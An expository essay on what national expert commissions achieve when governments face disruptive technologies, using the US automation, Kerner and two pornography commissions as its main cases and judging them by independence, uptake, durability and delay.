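# What National Expert Commissions Accomplish When Governments Confront Disruptive Technologies

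## What an expert commission is and how its results are judged

An expert commission is a temporary advisory panel, with at least one member from outside government, that must deliver a public report. Governments often appoint one when an unfamiliar technology raises questions that officials do not feel ready to answer. Tama (2011), in *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels*, traces the practice in the United States to President Theodore Roosevelt, who appointed panels on waterways, conservation and monetary policy. Congress followed in 1947, when it chose former president Herbert Hoover to lead a study of how to shrink the federal government. By the 1960s commissions were studying riots, drug use and pornography, and later ones studied computer privacy, in vitro fertilisation, cyberattacks and artificial intelligence.

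Commissions have a poor reputation in Washington. Even Tama, a political scientist who defends them, concedes that politicians often create them to avoid contentious issues. But he credits them with some of the largest reorganisations of American government since 1980. Whether they produce lasting policy or mainly help politicians delay decisions and win approval depends partly on what counts as a commission and what counts as a result.

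Tama gave the more exact definition in a 2011 book on national security commissions, which Holsti, Dahl and colleagues (2012) review in *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16*. He defines a commission as "a temporary panel of two or more people", at least one of them a private citizen, created by Congress or the executive branch. It has only advisory powers and must produce a final report within four years. Congress's joint inquiry into the attacks of September 11, 2001 does not qualify because no private citizen sat on it. Tama also left out General Wayne Downing's report on the 1996 bombing of Khobar Towers in Saudi Arabia as the work of one person, although Erik Dahl, one of the reviewers, points out that Downing led a task force and perhaps belonged on the list. The definition also excludes regulatory bodies such as the Federal Communications Commission, because they make binding rules. Tama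 considered only the United States, but without the reference to Congress the definition fits panels in other countries well enough.

### Who creates a commission

Congress creates a commission by passing a law. Congressional leaders then usually choose some or all of the members, and the commission reports back to Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026) counts 174 such bodies between 1989 and 2025, including some set up to organise anniversaries. A president can create a commission by order, name its members and receive its report. The head of a department can do much the same on a smaller scale.

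The types overlap. Congress created the first of the two American pornography commissions, which reported in 1970, but left every appointment to the president, so the commission would not meet the Congressional Research Service's definition of a congressional commission. Who creates a commission affects how quickly it can start work, as well as who controls it. Tama argues that Congress takes much longer to set up a commission and fill its seats, and that the chance for reform may pass in the meantime.

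The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) has regulated many American commissions since October 1972, though no single statute creates them. According to ACUS's *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, a guide from the federal agency that studies administrative procedure, the act covers groups that advise the president or executive agencies, whether a statute, the president or an agency set them up. Congress passed it amid a perception that some committees duplicated one another, wasted effort and lacked oversight, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees*. A committee under the act must file a charter, with an estimate of how often it will meet, and must generally meet in public. Whether the act binds a commission that Congress creates can depend on who appoints most of the members and who receives the report. Congress often settles this in the commission's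 own statute, sometimes exempting the commission but still requiring public hearings.

Britain relies less on legislation. A minister can appoint a departmental committee of outsiders to advise on a subject the department handles, as the Home Office did with a committee on obscenity and film censorship chaired by the philosopher Bernard Williams. The Crown formally appoints a royal commission, which gives it more ceremony and prestige, but ministers still choose its members and write its terms of reference. Canada and Australia also use royal commissions, and their statutes let commissioners compel witnesses to appear.

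### From mandate to survival

A commission's mandate sets out the questions, powers, budget and deadline that its creator gives it. *Designing Congressional Commissions* (Straus, 2022) shows how much mandates vary in detail. Congress gave a commission on antitrust law four short duties, but told the commission on the 2008 financial crisis to examine 22 specific factors. A mandate's wording can also settle part of the answer in advance. The second pornography commission, which reported in 1986, had to recommend more effective ways to contain the spread of pornography, which left it little room to conclude that containment was unnecessary.

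The congressional commissions that Straus examined had between 5 and 33 members, and the time allowed for appointing them ranged from 15 days to 18 months. Most are bipartisan, usually because leaders of both parties appoint members. A large panel can represent more interests, which may help its proposals later, but it is harder to run. Most commissioners receive expenses but no pay, so they do the work around their jobs.

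Staff and money vary even more. Individual commissions have spent from several hundred thousand dollars to over $13 million, according to another Congressional Research Service study. The 9/11 Commission, which Congress created in 2002 to investigate the attacks, employed about 75 people. Straus warns that hiring staff and finding offices can take six months or more, which leaves less time for the study when Congress has set a calendar date for the report.

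Commissioners then gather evidence, mostly through hearings and requests to agencies, and sometimes by paying for new research. They have little power to compel it. A statute may require agencies to hand over information but provide no way to enforce the requirement. Straus found only 12 congressional commissions since 1989 with authority to issue subpoenas, and one of those, on gambling, could demand documents but not testimony. This lack of power especially limits a commission on a new technology, since the companies that sell the technology may hold much of the evidence.

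Commissioners end their deliberations with a vote, normally decided by simple majority. Congress occasionally sets a higher threshold. A commission on the future of Medicare, for example, could include only recommendations that 11 of its 17 members approved. Members who disagree may publish a minority report alongside the majority's findings, but many choose not to because a unanimous report has more political force. Slade Gorton, a former senator on the 9/11 Commission, said that he and others decided against minority opinions that would have weakened the final document. As a result, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the members of a unanimous commission agreed or withheld their objections.

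Deadlines for the final report range from under six months to three years or more. About half of congressional commissions send the report to both Congress and the president. Some must attach draft legislation, so lawmakers don't have to turn the recommendations into a bill themselves.

Commissioners have little control over what happens after they report. Congress usually doesn't have to act on a report or even reply to it. The law rarely imposes a duty to respond, which requires an official to accept the recommendations or explain publicly why not. A few statutes go further. In five rounds of military base closures from 1988 to 2005, once the president had approved a commission's list, it took effect unless Congress rejected the whole list.

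A report's reception can also change after publication. In January 2001 a commission under the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman warned that an attack on American soil was likely within 25 years. The press barely covered the report, and the new administration largely ignored it. After the September 11 attacks, Senator Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill based on the commission's main proposal, and by November 2002 Congress had created the Department of Homeland Security.

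Legislators who enact a recommendation often alter it. The 9/11 Commission called for a director of national intelligence. Congress created the post in 2004 but, as Loch Johnson complains in Holsti and colleagues, stripped it of meaningful authority over budgets and personnel. An enacted recommendation must also survive, and by then the commission has usually closed. Some members of the 9/11 Commission kept lobbying with private money. An organisation that continues, promotes or tracks a commission's work in this way is a successor body. Even so, Glenn Hastedt judged in the same set of reviews in 2012 that the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which also resulted from the commission's recommendations, existed in law but had been "virtually invisible" under two presidents.

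### Four yardsticks

**Independence** is the degree to which findings follow from evidence and deliberation rather than from the wishes of the appointing authority or the members' own interests. The evidence for it is indirect: who chose the members, how the mandate was worded, who controlled the staff, and whether the findings hurt the appointing authority. President Lyndon Johnson's commission on the urban riots of 1967 embarrassed him by implying that his social programmes were failing, which is decent evidence that he did not dictate the text. It doesn't prove that the members had open minds, since commissioners may have causes of their own. A report that pleases the president can also be independent.

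**Uptake** is the adoption of recommendations by legislators, agencies or courts. Tama counted a commission as successful if the government fully or partly adopted its main proposals within two years. He also asked participants to rate each commission's impact from one to five. The two-year limit makes commissions comparable but misses late successes. President George W. Bush rejected the main proposals of the Iraq Study Group, a bipartisan panel that reported in December 2006. Barack Obama, who had embraced them as a senator, took office a little over two years after the report, and Tama credits the group with guiding Obama's policy. Hastedt thinks this overstates the influence of a report that neither Bush nor Congress had embraced.

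Adoption of a recommendation also doesn't show that the commission caused it. Hastedt traces the idea of a director of national intelligence back to at least 1971, decades before the 9/11 Commission endorsed it. A congressional aide told Tama that the Department of Homeland Security would not exist without the Hart-Rudman commission. The aide's statement is good evidence that the people drafting the bill relied on the commission's report, but much weaker evidence of what Congress would have done after September 11 without it.

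**Durability** is whether an adopted recommendation is still in force and in use years later. Tama deliberately left it out because commissions disband and cannot control what others do with their proposals. Dahl accepts the reasoning but notes that it "sets the bar rather low". Leaving durability out is a fair way to grade commissioners, but it is less helpful to a government deciding whether to appoint a commission, because a law that lapses or that nobody applies has not dealt with the problem. Bad rules can also last for decades, so durability does not establish merit.

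**Time elapsed before a decision** runs from the creation of the commission until the government acts on the report or openly refuses to, and it has no end if the government never answers. This is the hardest of the four to interpret. Two years may be what a serious study needs, or may be long enough for the public to lose interest. The delay after the report is more informative, because the commissioners have finished their study by then.

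These measures can give very different results, as an invented case shows. Suppose a legislature appoints nine people to study delivery drones, five of whom work for drone manufacturers. They report in ten months with ten recommendations, and eight months later the legislature enacts eight of them. Six years later, the manufacturers have moved to heavier, self-piloting aircraft that the rules do not cover. The legislature has repealed two of the eight rules, the aviation agency has stopped enforcing five, and one remains in use. The commission did very well on uptake and got a decision within 18 months. By Tama's measure it succeeded. But only one rule lasted, and the commission's independence was doubtful from the start because most of its members worked for the manufacturers.

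### The two pornography commissions

The U.S. commissions of 1970 and 1986 on pornography can be compared unusually directly because the same national government asked two different panels to study much the same subject. Congress created the first in *Public Law 90-100* (1967), which gave it eighteen members and a deadline of January 31, 1970. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Commission on Obscenity and Pornography*, the panel advised Congress to concentrate on protecting juveniles and unwilling adults and to leave consenting adults alone, and President Richard Nixon repudiated its report. Attorney General William French Smith set up the second commission in February 1985 at President Ronald Reagan's request, with eleven members, one year and $400,000. The first had two years and $2 million, a budget about sixteen times as large after inflation. The Attorney General's Commission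 on Pornography (1986) linked pornography with aggression towards women and called for stronger law enforcement.

The commissions on pornography belong among technology commissions because each followed a change in how people could copy and distribute sexual material. Cheap printing and small-gauge film had widened the market before 1967. By 1985 home video, cable television and recorded telephone services had brought it into private houses, where controls on shops and cinemas did not apply. The Attorney General's Commission on Pornography made the same argument, citing videotape, the computer and competition in telecommunications, and called the 1970 analysis "starkly obsolete". It expected someone to re-examine its own work in 2002.

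The comparison is weak in one important respect, because people were arguing mainly about content and morals and only secondarily about a device. In the 1967 law, Congress asked about harm, crime, the definition of obscenity and the constitutional limits on censorship, and named no machine. Someone who thinks a sexual image wrong on paper will probably think it wrong on videotape, and expertise about video recorders will not change that. A commission on computer security can at least hope that its members will agree on what counts as a failure. The 1986 commissioners also acknowledged that society had changed along with the technology, and that they were different people from their predecessors, many with different views. New technology alone therefore cannot explain why the two panels disagreed.

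## Why governments appoint commissions

Besides getting advice, politicians can use a commission to show concern, gain time or share the blame for an unpopular decision. They can get much of this before the commissioners write anything. Tama, in *A Theory of Commission Influence* (2011), lists the motives scholars have proposed since the 1940s: obtaining ideas, building consensus, finding political cover, defusing public pressure, forestalling an unwanted measure, breaking a deadlock in Congress and getting around an obstructive bureaucracy.

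When the Social Security pension system was running short of money in 1982, a commission under the economist Alan Greenspan gave the Reagan White House and congressional Democrats enough political cover to agree on a compromise. The next year, Reagan used a panel under Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, to win congressional backing for the MX, a bitterly contested nuclear missile. Tama notes that Herbert Hoover admitted in his memoirs to creating commissions as president chiefly to keep gadflies occupied.

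A commission can also help a president head off an inquiry that someone else would control. In January 2004 David Kay, who had led the search for Iraqi weapons, told a Senate committee that the prewar intelligence had been wrong. Nine days later President George W. Bush created a commission to examine the issue. He chose its members himself, and it reported in March 2005, after he had won re-election. Tama calls the administration's motivation "deeply political" in *Terrorism and National Security Reform*.

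The political scientist Amy Zegart, in *Blue Ribbons, Black Boxes* (2004), sorted presidential commissions by the people they are supposed to influence. Presidents use some commissions to win public support for a policy they already favour, some to give officials new facts and ideas, and some to bring rival interests to an agreement. This distinction is useful for judging whether a commission succeeded, since one appointed to help unions and employers settle may do its job without changing any voter's mind.

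Weldon Johnson, a sociologist on the staff of the 1970 pornography commission, gave a more cynical account in *The Pornography Report* (1971). He thought governments often appoint commissions to deal with "political hot potatoes", issues on which they are not ready to act but want to show concern. The appointment gives them a reason to wait, and two years of discussion by prominent people, with orderly hearings and an interim report, should calm the controversy before the final report arrives. In his view, the choice of members helps, because appointers pick people who will tend to build a case rather than look for facts. They also like to have at least one priest, one minister and one rabbi on a panel about pornography, alcohol or sex.

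Weldon Johnson did not think delay made commissions worthless, and his own commission's report was highly topical when it came out. Tama's finding that many national security commissions influenced reforms also suggests that governments do not appoint them only to delay decisions. But motives are hard to observe, because the people who create a commission give respectable reasons for it, and legislators who vote for the same bill may want different things from it. It is easier to check whether the government put off a decision and whether interest in the issue faded in the meantime.

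### The automation commission of 1964 to 1966

The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress seems at first to have been appointed to let a political controversy cool. In the early 1960s many Americans feared that machines would take their jobs. Unemployment had crept up from about 3 percent at the end of the Korean War, and it was higher at the peak of each boom than at the peak of the one before. Some people blamed automation, the use of self-regulating and computer-controlled machines in factories and offices. The economist Robert Heilbroner, quoted in The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety*, warned that human labour was gradually becoming redundant. The historian Andrew McGee, in *Confronting Automation*, describes a growing "automation panic" in the press and among the public.

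President Lyndon Johnson called for a high-level commission in his *State of the Union* address of January 1964. In March he sent Congress a draft bill with a short *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker* (1964), in which he asked for advice on getting the most benefit from new technology with the least harm. Yet a standing committee on labour relations had already given the White House a report on automation in January 1962, and Johnson had just asked that committee to look at the subject again. Senators had been proposing a commission since July 1963 and had heard 26 witnesses by the following summer, according to the U.S. Senate's hearing record, *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964). This earlier work slightly supports the delay theory, although a new president could reasonably want a fuller study.

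Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress in August 1964, and its members first met in January 1965. They had a year to describe the pace of technological change, predict its effects on jobs over the next decade and recommend what governments should do. The fourteen members included Walter Reuther of the United Automobile Workers and two other union leaders, the heads of IBM, Polaroid and Texas Instruments, the civil rights leader Whitney Young and the economist Robert Solow. Thomas Watson of IBM joined the discussions but dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers, because his company made and sold them.

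*Technology and the American Economy* (1966) rejected the view that automation had caused the high unemployment of the previous decade. The commissioners accepted that change had sped up. Output per hour of work in the private economy had grown by about 2 percent a year before 1947 and by 3.2 percent a year since, though outside farming the rise was only from 2 to 2.5 percent. A study they ordered of 20 major innovations found that the usual gap between a technical discovery and recognition of its commercial potential had shrunk from 30 years in the period before the First World War to 9 years in the period after the Second. But the commissioners saw no sharp break in the pace of change and expected none in the next ten years.

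The commissioners explained unemployment by comparing growth in demand with growth in what the workforce could produce. If each hour of work yields 3 percent more than last year, the labour force grows by 1.5 percent and average working hours fall by 0.5 percent, the country must produce 4 percent more goods and services to keep unemployment steady. If people and governments buy less than that, unemployment rises. Output grew by only 2.4 percent a year between 1953 and 1960, and unemployment went up. After 1960 output grew by a little over 4.5 percent a year, and unemployment fell from 5.6 percent to 4.1 percent by the end of 1965. The commissioners wrote that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". They argued that technology helped determine which workers lost their jobs, but total demand largely determined how many were out of work and for how long.

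The fall in unemployment after 1960 is good evidence for this view, since firms had not stopped installing machines, but it is less informative about the distant future. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books in December 1966 drew a comparison with horses. The number of horses in the United States rose until about 1910, so a commission studying the subject in 1907 could have projected steady growth in work for horses. Trucks and tractors then replaced them, and no amount of government spending could have prevented it. The reviewer did not expect the same fate for people, who can vote. But as machines do more of the work, a country has to decide how to divide income between workers and the owners of machines, and keeping demand high does not settle that. The reviewer thought the commissioners had skipped this question for the sake of agreement.

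The commission's members had agreed only up to a point. In comments printed with the report, the three union leaders and two other members complained that it lacked urgency, while two executives thought it gave too little credit to the benefits of technology. Congress had also told the commission to look only ten years ahead. According to *Automation and Job Loss* (2014), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, the claim about jobs and work proved true for the 1960s, but economists dispute whether it will stay true.

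The automation commission did not think that managing demand would be enough. It expected some people to remain last in line for jobs however fast the economy grew, and it wanted the government to act as their employer of last resort. It proposed a five-year programme, starting with about $2 billion for 500,000 full-time jobs in places such as hospitals, schools and parks. It estimated that those and similar services could use as many as 5.3 million people with few skills.

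The commission also recommended a floor under family income and asked Congress to give "serious study" to a negative income tax. At the time, a family of five paid no income tax whether it earned $500 a year or $3,500. Under a negative income tax, the government would pay the poorer family an allowance and reduce it by less than a dollar for each extra dollar the family earned, so that working still paid. Existing welfare benefits generally fell by a full dollar for every dollar earned. Cost estimates ranged from $2 billion to over $20 billion a year, depending on how high Congress set the floor. The commission was bolder about jobs, for which it named a sum and a timetable, than about income, for which it requested another study.

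By February 1966, when the report came out, unemployment had fallen to 3.8 percent from 5.0 percent in August 1964, according to Conversable Economist. The war in Vietnam was likely to push it lower, and people had begun to worry about inflation. The alarm in the press may have eased even earlier. Jack Ludwig (1966), who distrusted the optimists, complained that dozens of reassuring articles had appeared as soon as the president named the commission. Its chairman, the economist Howard Bowen, insisted that the issues were as urgent as a year before. Even so, the boom must have made it harder to interest Congress in jobs for the unemployed.

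Automation had become a less contentious political issue, but the commission had little to do with that. The government had cut taxes early in 1964, before the commission existed, and President Johnson called the cut "one of our weapons against the threat of automation". The general level of unemployment had caused most of the alarm, and the commissioners mostly confirmed the reasoning behind the policy Johnson had already adopted to address it. In June 1965, while still at work, they also unanimously urged congressional leaders to raise unemployment benefits and pay them for longer.

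Politicians shelved the commission's more ambitious proposals "amid economic shifts and political caution", according to a 2023 article excerpted by the history website Bunk. Congress was paying for public service jobs by 1976, when it sent President Gerald Ford a bill to extend them (*Enrolled Bill H.R. 12987*, Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, 1976). But the commission probably doesn't deserve credit for this, since it was an emergency programme in a much weaker economy, ten years after the report.

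Another commission gave the negative income tax serious study. In January 1968 President Johnson asked Ben Heineman, a railway executive, to lead a two-year inquiry into welfare and related programmes. The member list in the Social Security Administration's *History of SSA During the Johnson Administration 1963-1968* includes Solow, Watson and Anna Rosenberg Hoffman, all of whom had sat on the automation commission. An abstract of the *Heineman Commission Proposal* attributes the inquiry partly to the administration's wish to put off action until after the 1968 election. Heineman's panel recommended a universal negative income tax in November 1969, after Johnson had left office. By then President Nixon had announced a smaller version. Nixon's plan passed the House of Representatives by 88 votes in 1970, according to Remapping Debate's *The rise and fall of guaranteed income*, but never became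 law.

Heineman's commission fits Weldon Johnson's account much better than the automation commission does. Heineman's commission took up a subject that an expert panel had already considered, its work was scheduled to continue past an election, and the president who appointed it never had to respond to its report. A government can also delay after a commission reports, as Canada did for about a decade before it passed a law on reproductive technology.

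### Whether a commission wins public approval

Governments also use commissions for legitimation, that is, to make a decision, or the lack of one, more acceptable to the public. People who distrust a president might accept a policy more readily if they hear that independent experts recommended it.

In *Attitudes Toward Delegation to Presidential Commissions* (2017), political scientists David Miller and Andrew Reeves used four survey experiments to compare reactions to a president who acted alone with reactions to one who used a commission. They recruited respondents through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon service that pays people to do small tasks online.

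Miller and Reeves described one of the four experiments in The Conversation in 2021. It concerned President Barack Obama's Task Force on 21st Century Policing, which had recommended independent investigations when police kill civilians. All respondents read a short summary of a policy encouraging such investigations, but the researchers randomly varied who got the credit. One group read that the policy came from the federal government, and another that it came from Obama. A third read that Obama had announced it on the task force's recommendation, and a fourth read this along with a description of the co-chairs' expertise. Respondents then rated Obama's handling of relations between the police and the public, and judged whether police departments or independent investigators could investigate such deaths fairly.

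Crediting the task force made no significant difference to Obama's ratings, even when respondents read about the co-chairs' expertise, and it made little difference to their confidence in the investigations. Miller and Reeves found the same pattern in all four experiments, whether the president used a commission to form a policy or to carry one out.

A survey can miss a small effect, so finding no significant difference does not prove that there was none. Mechanical Turk workers are also not a random sample of Americans, although random assignment still makes the comparison between groups fair. All four experiments concerned Obama, and many respondents had presumably already made up their minds about him. Still, if commissions greatly increased a president's approval, at least one of the four experiments would probably have detected it.

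Other research gives some support to this result. Reeves and Rogowski, in *Unilateral Powers, Public Opinion, and the Presidency*, found in four nationally representative surveys that Americans dislike the general idea of a president acting alone. But they seem to care less about procedure when judging a particular policy. *Executive Power in Crisis* describes an experiment with more than 8,000 American adults during the coronavirus pandemic. Respondents did not judge policies differently when the president imposed them instead of going through Congress. Their party and ideology predicted their views much better than the procedure did.

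Weldon Johnson noticed that readers praised a commission's report as a landmark if they liked its findings and attacked its methods if they did not. If he was right, a commission will do little to persuade people who dislike a policy, which is what a president would most want it to do.

But if voters approve of a president who appoints a commission about as much as one who acts, a president who would rather not act loses little by appointing one. Reeves suggests that presidents can therefore use commissions to appear active without a backlash for inaction. That goes a little further than the evidence, because respondents gave their opinions minutes after reading about a decision. They might be less forgiving of a president who had ignored the commission's report for two years.

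Experiments in which people read a vignette, a one-paragraph invented news item about a task force, also cannot test much of what a commission may do. Reagan needed Scowcroft's panel to win votes in Congress, not to impress the public at large, and a member who feared attack for supporting the missile could point to the panel. Judges may use a commission's evidence when they decide whether a law is constitutional, whatever the public thinks of the commissioners. Newspapers may report months of hearings and interview the commissioners, so that voters hear about an issue they would otherwise have missed. The experiments are good evidence against the claim that a commission's name makes a policy more popular, but they leave open how much commissions influence legislators, courts and the press.

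### How appointers lose control

Appointing a commission to gain time is risky because the government cannot write the commission's report. President Johnson discovered this after he appointed the National Advisory Commission on Civil Disorders, under Governor Otto Kerner of Illinois, on July 28, 1967, with riots still going on in Detroit. He asked it what had happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again, according to UJPLI's *Presidential Commissions*. Johnson had an urgent problem and no quick solution, so a panel of respectable people must have looked like a sensible way to gain time.

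President Johnson gained seven months by appointing the Kerner Commission. In February 1968 it reported that white institutions had created the ghetto and were maintaining it, and that the country was moving toward "two societies, one black, one white—separate and unequal". The report sold more than two million copies and embarrassed Johnson at the start of an election year. As Tama observes, it led to no significant changes, so Johnson did not get a policy from it either.

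Appointers have some influence over a commission because they choose its members and usually word its questions. President Johnson had chosen mostly moderate, established figures. But a commission provides political cover only if people believe it is independent, and the prominent outsiders who make it credible have their own reputations to protect. A president can't easily dismiss them for reaching an unwelcome conclusion, and has to expect them to publish it. Rhett Dawson, who directed the staff of two later commissions, compared creating one to "watching a hog learning to ice-skate", because the hog goes wherever it wants.

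A deadline adds to the risk because a president can tell critics to wait for the report only until a known date. If Miller and Reeves are right that a commission earns a president no extra approval, little besides the extra time offsets that risk. One of President Johnson's commissions also got ahead of another. As Remapping Debate points out, the Kerner Commission's report endorsed a guaranteed income less than two months after Johnson had given Heineman two years to study the question.

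## How two pornography commissions reached opposite findings

In 1970 an American commission found no evidence that sexually explicit material was a significant cause of crime, and most of its members wanted to let adults buy it freely. In 1986 another commission concluded that sexually violent material contributed to violence against women, and it wanted more prosecutions. Critics accused each panel of starting from its conclusion. Both accusations have some truth, but the panels also looked at different material and used different standards of proof, so their findings conflict less than their recommendations do.

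### Members, mandates and money

President Lyndon Johnson named the 1970 commission's eighteen original members on January 2, 1968, three months after Congress created it, according to the history thesis *Obscenity and pornography* (Gould, 2010). William Lockhart, dean of the University of Minnesota Law School, became chairman. Weldon Johnson, the staff sociologist, counted seven professors, five lawyers and three clergymen among the members, and thought that at least six had a background in research. Four had ties to publishing, television or film, and two belonged to organised campaigns against pornography. The American Library Association had opposed creating a commission but then lobbied for a librarian to have a seat, and the president appointed the director of the University of Michigan's library.

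President Nixon chose only one member, Charles Keating, the founder of Citizens for Decent Literature. Nixon gave him the seat after Kenneth Keating resigned to become ambassador to India, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia.

Attorney General Edwin Meese announced the eleven members of the later commission in 1985. Its chairman was Henry Hudson, a prosecutor from Arlington, Virginia, although *Meese Commission on Pornography (1985–86)*, by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, names Meese as chairman. A photograph in *Attorney General's Commission on Pornography (1986)* (Schultz, 2009) shows Hudson handing Meese the finished report.

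Several of Hudson's fellow commissioners had strong public commitments or close ties to the administration. James Dobson ran Focus on the Family, a conservative Christian organisation with a daily radio programme. Bruce Ritter, a priest, had founded shelters for runaway children. Tex Lezar had been counsellor to Smith. But the panel also included Judith Becker, a psychologist who studied and treated sexual offenders; Park Dietz, a forensic psychiatrist; and Frederick Schauer, a law professor who had written books on obscenity and free speech.

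The wording of the 1986 mandate favoured regulation, and Christianity Today's *Reagan Administration Names Panel to Study Pornography* (1985) reported that the panel would recommend ways to control pornography. The 1970 commission's mandate also favoured regulation, since Congress told it to recommend action "to regulate effectively the flow of such traffic" without interfering with constitutional rights. Most of the 1970 commissioners nevertheless recommended less regulation, which is decent evidence that their mandate did not determine the result.

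| | 1970 commission | 1986 commission |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | Congress | Attorney General Smith, at President Reagan's request |
| Who chose the members | President Johnson, with one replacement by President Nixon | The attorney general |
| Members and chairman | 18, under William Lockhart | 11, under Henry Hudson |
| Time and money | Two years and $2 million | One year and about a sixteenth of the money, after inflation |
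| New academic research | Surveys, experiments and studies of crime | None |
| Public hearings | Two | Hearings in six cities |
| Dissent | Hill, Link and Keating, plus a minority statement by Larsen and Wolfgang | Becker and Levine |

The difference in funding mattered most for research. The 1986 commissioners regretted that they could not commission studies, because their discussions had raised questions too specific for existing research to answer. They had to rely on experiments that other researchers had designed around their own interests.

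### What the 1970 commission studied

Lockhart's commission split into four panels and divided its research budget among their subjects: 40 percent for effects, 25 percent for traffic and distribution, 20 percent for "positive approaches" such as sex education, and 15 percent for legal analysis. It published the research in a series of technical reports, with separate volumes on the industry, the national survey, and erotica and antisocial behaviour (Commission on Obscenity and Pornography, 1971). Critics could therefore check the studies themselves.

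The staff first had to turn the public's fears into effects they could measure. Weldon Johnson and his colleagues listed 36 supposed consequences of exposure to erotica, from homicide and incest to "ennui" and marital pleasure. In their findings, they described what a picture or text showed, such as intercourse, oral sex, or sex involving whips or belts, and avoided the word "pornography" because people mostly use it to express disapproval.

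The commission's studies found that delinquent and non-delinquent youths were much alike in the age at which they first saw erotic material, and in how much and what kind they saw. Many officials had thought they already had evidence of harm. In 1967 the medical director of a Philadelphia court told Congress that many delinquents who came before it read "smut" and obscene comic books. This is not evidence of cause unless we also know what other young people read. If 80 percent of delinquents and 80 percent of other young people have seen pornography, exposure does not distinguish the two groups.

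Surveys found that people who had seen more erotica tended to start having sex earlier, and in some age groups had it more often. The commission considered three explanations. Erotica might encourage sexual activity, sexually active people might seek out erotica, or something else, such as having permissive friends, might lead to both. A survey taken at a single time cannot easily distinguish between these explanations, so the staff turned to experiments, in which researchers control who sees what.

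In the best-known experiment, the subjects looked at erotic material on fifteen days over three weeks. They became markedly less aroused by it and less interested. Other experiments also found no lasting change in people's sexual behavior. The commission concluded that erotica probably did not determine the habits of adults or college-age youths, although the other two explanations for the survey results remained open.

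Reviewers dismissed the fifteen-day result as obvious. More serious objections are that three weeks is a short time and that people who volunteer to watch erotica for a researcher may differ from people who do not. The psychologist Victor Cline, whose critique appeared with the commission's report, also complained about its reliance on what people said about themselves. Weldon Johnson replied that every experiment has such flaws, and that a critic should show how a particular flaw could have produced the result. This demand is fair when researchers find an effect but less persuasive when they find none, because a study can be too short to detect a slow change. The commission admitted that it could not adequately investigate long-term effects, and it had very little research on children.

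### What the public wanted

The commission's national survey drew more attention than almost anything else in the report. Gallup and Harris polls in 1969 had found that 85 percent of American adults favoured stricter laws on pornography and 76 percent wanted pornographic literature outlawed. The commission reported that 51 percent would be inclined to accept the availability of erotic material if someone clearly showed that it did no harm.

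Interviewers had first asked whether people should be allowed to read or see anything they wanted. About a third said yes, and 68 percent said some people should not be allowed to see some things. Two questions later, the interviewers asked each group whether proof about harm would change their minds. About 44 percent of adults had a view that depended on the evidence. Another 7 percent would allow the material even if it were harmful, and 35 percent would oppose it even if it were harmless. Adding the 44 percent to the 7 gives the commission's 51 percent, and adding it to the 35 gives 79 percent who would oppose the material if they thought it harmful.

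Cline accused the commission of manipulating statistics, but its survey results are compatible with the Gallup and Harris polls. People can want stricter laws because they believe pornography is dangerous. The survey shows that many Americans would have accepted repeal in 1970 if the commission had convinced them that pornography was harmless, not that most already wanted repeal. Even so, people may overestimate in an interview how readily they would change their minds. The answers gave the commissioners a reason to treat research on pornography's effects as central to deciding what the law should be.

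### Repeal for adults, and the case against it

*The President's Commission on Obscenity and Pornography (1970)*, by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, reprints the commission's main findings and recommendations. The commission found "no evidence to date" that explicit material played a significant role in causing crime or delinquency. The majority recommended repealing federal, state and local laws against selling or showing such material to consenting adults. They argued that the existing legal tests were too vague for juries and police to apply consistently, and that government should not restrict what adults read unless there is a clear threat of harm.

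The majority wanted to keep some restrictions. They would have let states prohibit the sale of sexual pictures, but not text, to young people, and they supported limits on public displays and unsolicited advertising by mail. They also called for a "massive" effort in sex education, reasoning that people who could get reliable information openly would have less need for unreliable information.

Two clergymen, Morton Hill and Winfrey Link, wrote a long dissent from the report of the Commission on Obscenity and Pornography, and Charles Keating concurred in it. Hill and Link argued that pornography eroded public morality, respect for human worth and attitudes to family love. They thought it "impossible, and totally unnecessary" to prove or disprove a link with crime. In his own report, Keating accused the majority of "complete moral anarchy", and in one heading he called the commission a runaway.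 He had taken no part in the panels, and he won an injunction that delayed publication.

The moral objection does not depend on the quality of the experiments. Someone who thinks pornography is degrading in itself will not change their mind on learning that delinquents and other teenagers have seen equal amounts of it. Harry Clor, a political scientist, doubted that questionnaires could measure changes in moral character. Weldon Johnson answered that nobody can study a harm until those who allege it say how to recognise it. He was right about research, but legislatures pass laws about dignity and decency without measuring either. The 1970 commission had good reason to reject unsupported claims about crime, but no survey or experiment could settle whether a legislature may, for moral reasons, restrict what adults read.

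Clor also charged that "libertarian ideology" had guided the commission. Dissenters pointed to the influence of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), to which Lockhart and the commission's general counsel belonged. The political scientist James Q. Wilson compared the report with that of a federal commission on violence, which had judged violent films harmful on similarly weak evidence. Wilson's argument is the most damaging, because it suggests that commissioners demand more proof that material is harmful when they are inclined to tolerate it. Weldon Johnson agreed that the violence commission had overstated its case and that cultural values had affected how people read the research. But he thought these were values most Americans shared, not a libertarian programme.

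### Did the research change anyone's mind?

Accounts differ on how well the 1970 commission followed the evidence. Gillman and colleagues write that most commissioners began by favouring stricter regulation and that their studies persuaded most of them otherwise, which would be impressive. Weldon Johnson, who attended the final deliberations, remembered them less favourably.

In July 1970 the commissioners met for two days near Washington. They spent the first day questioning the panel reports, especially the one on effects, and discussing sampling, the wording of survey questions and the reliability of crime statistics. The next day each commissioner presented conclusions, and hardly anyone referred to the research. The statements sounded much like those from the commission's first meetings two years earlier, except that members could now cite findings that supported what they already thought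 and dismiss others as irrelevant or badly designed. One commissioner, pressed to choose among four model laws, paused briefly with eyes closed and then shouted, "I'll take number two!"

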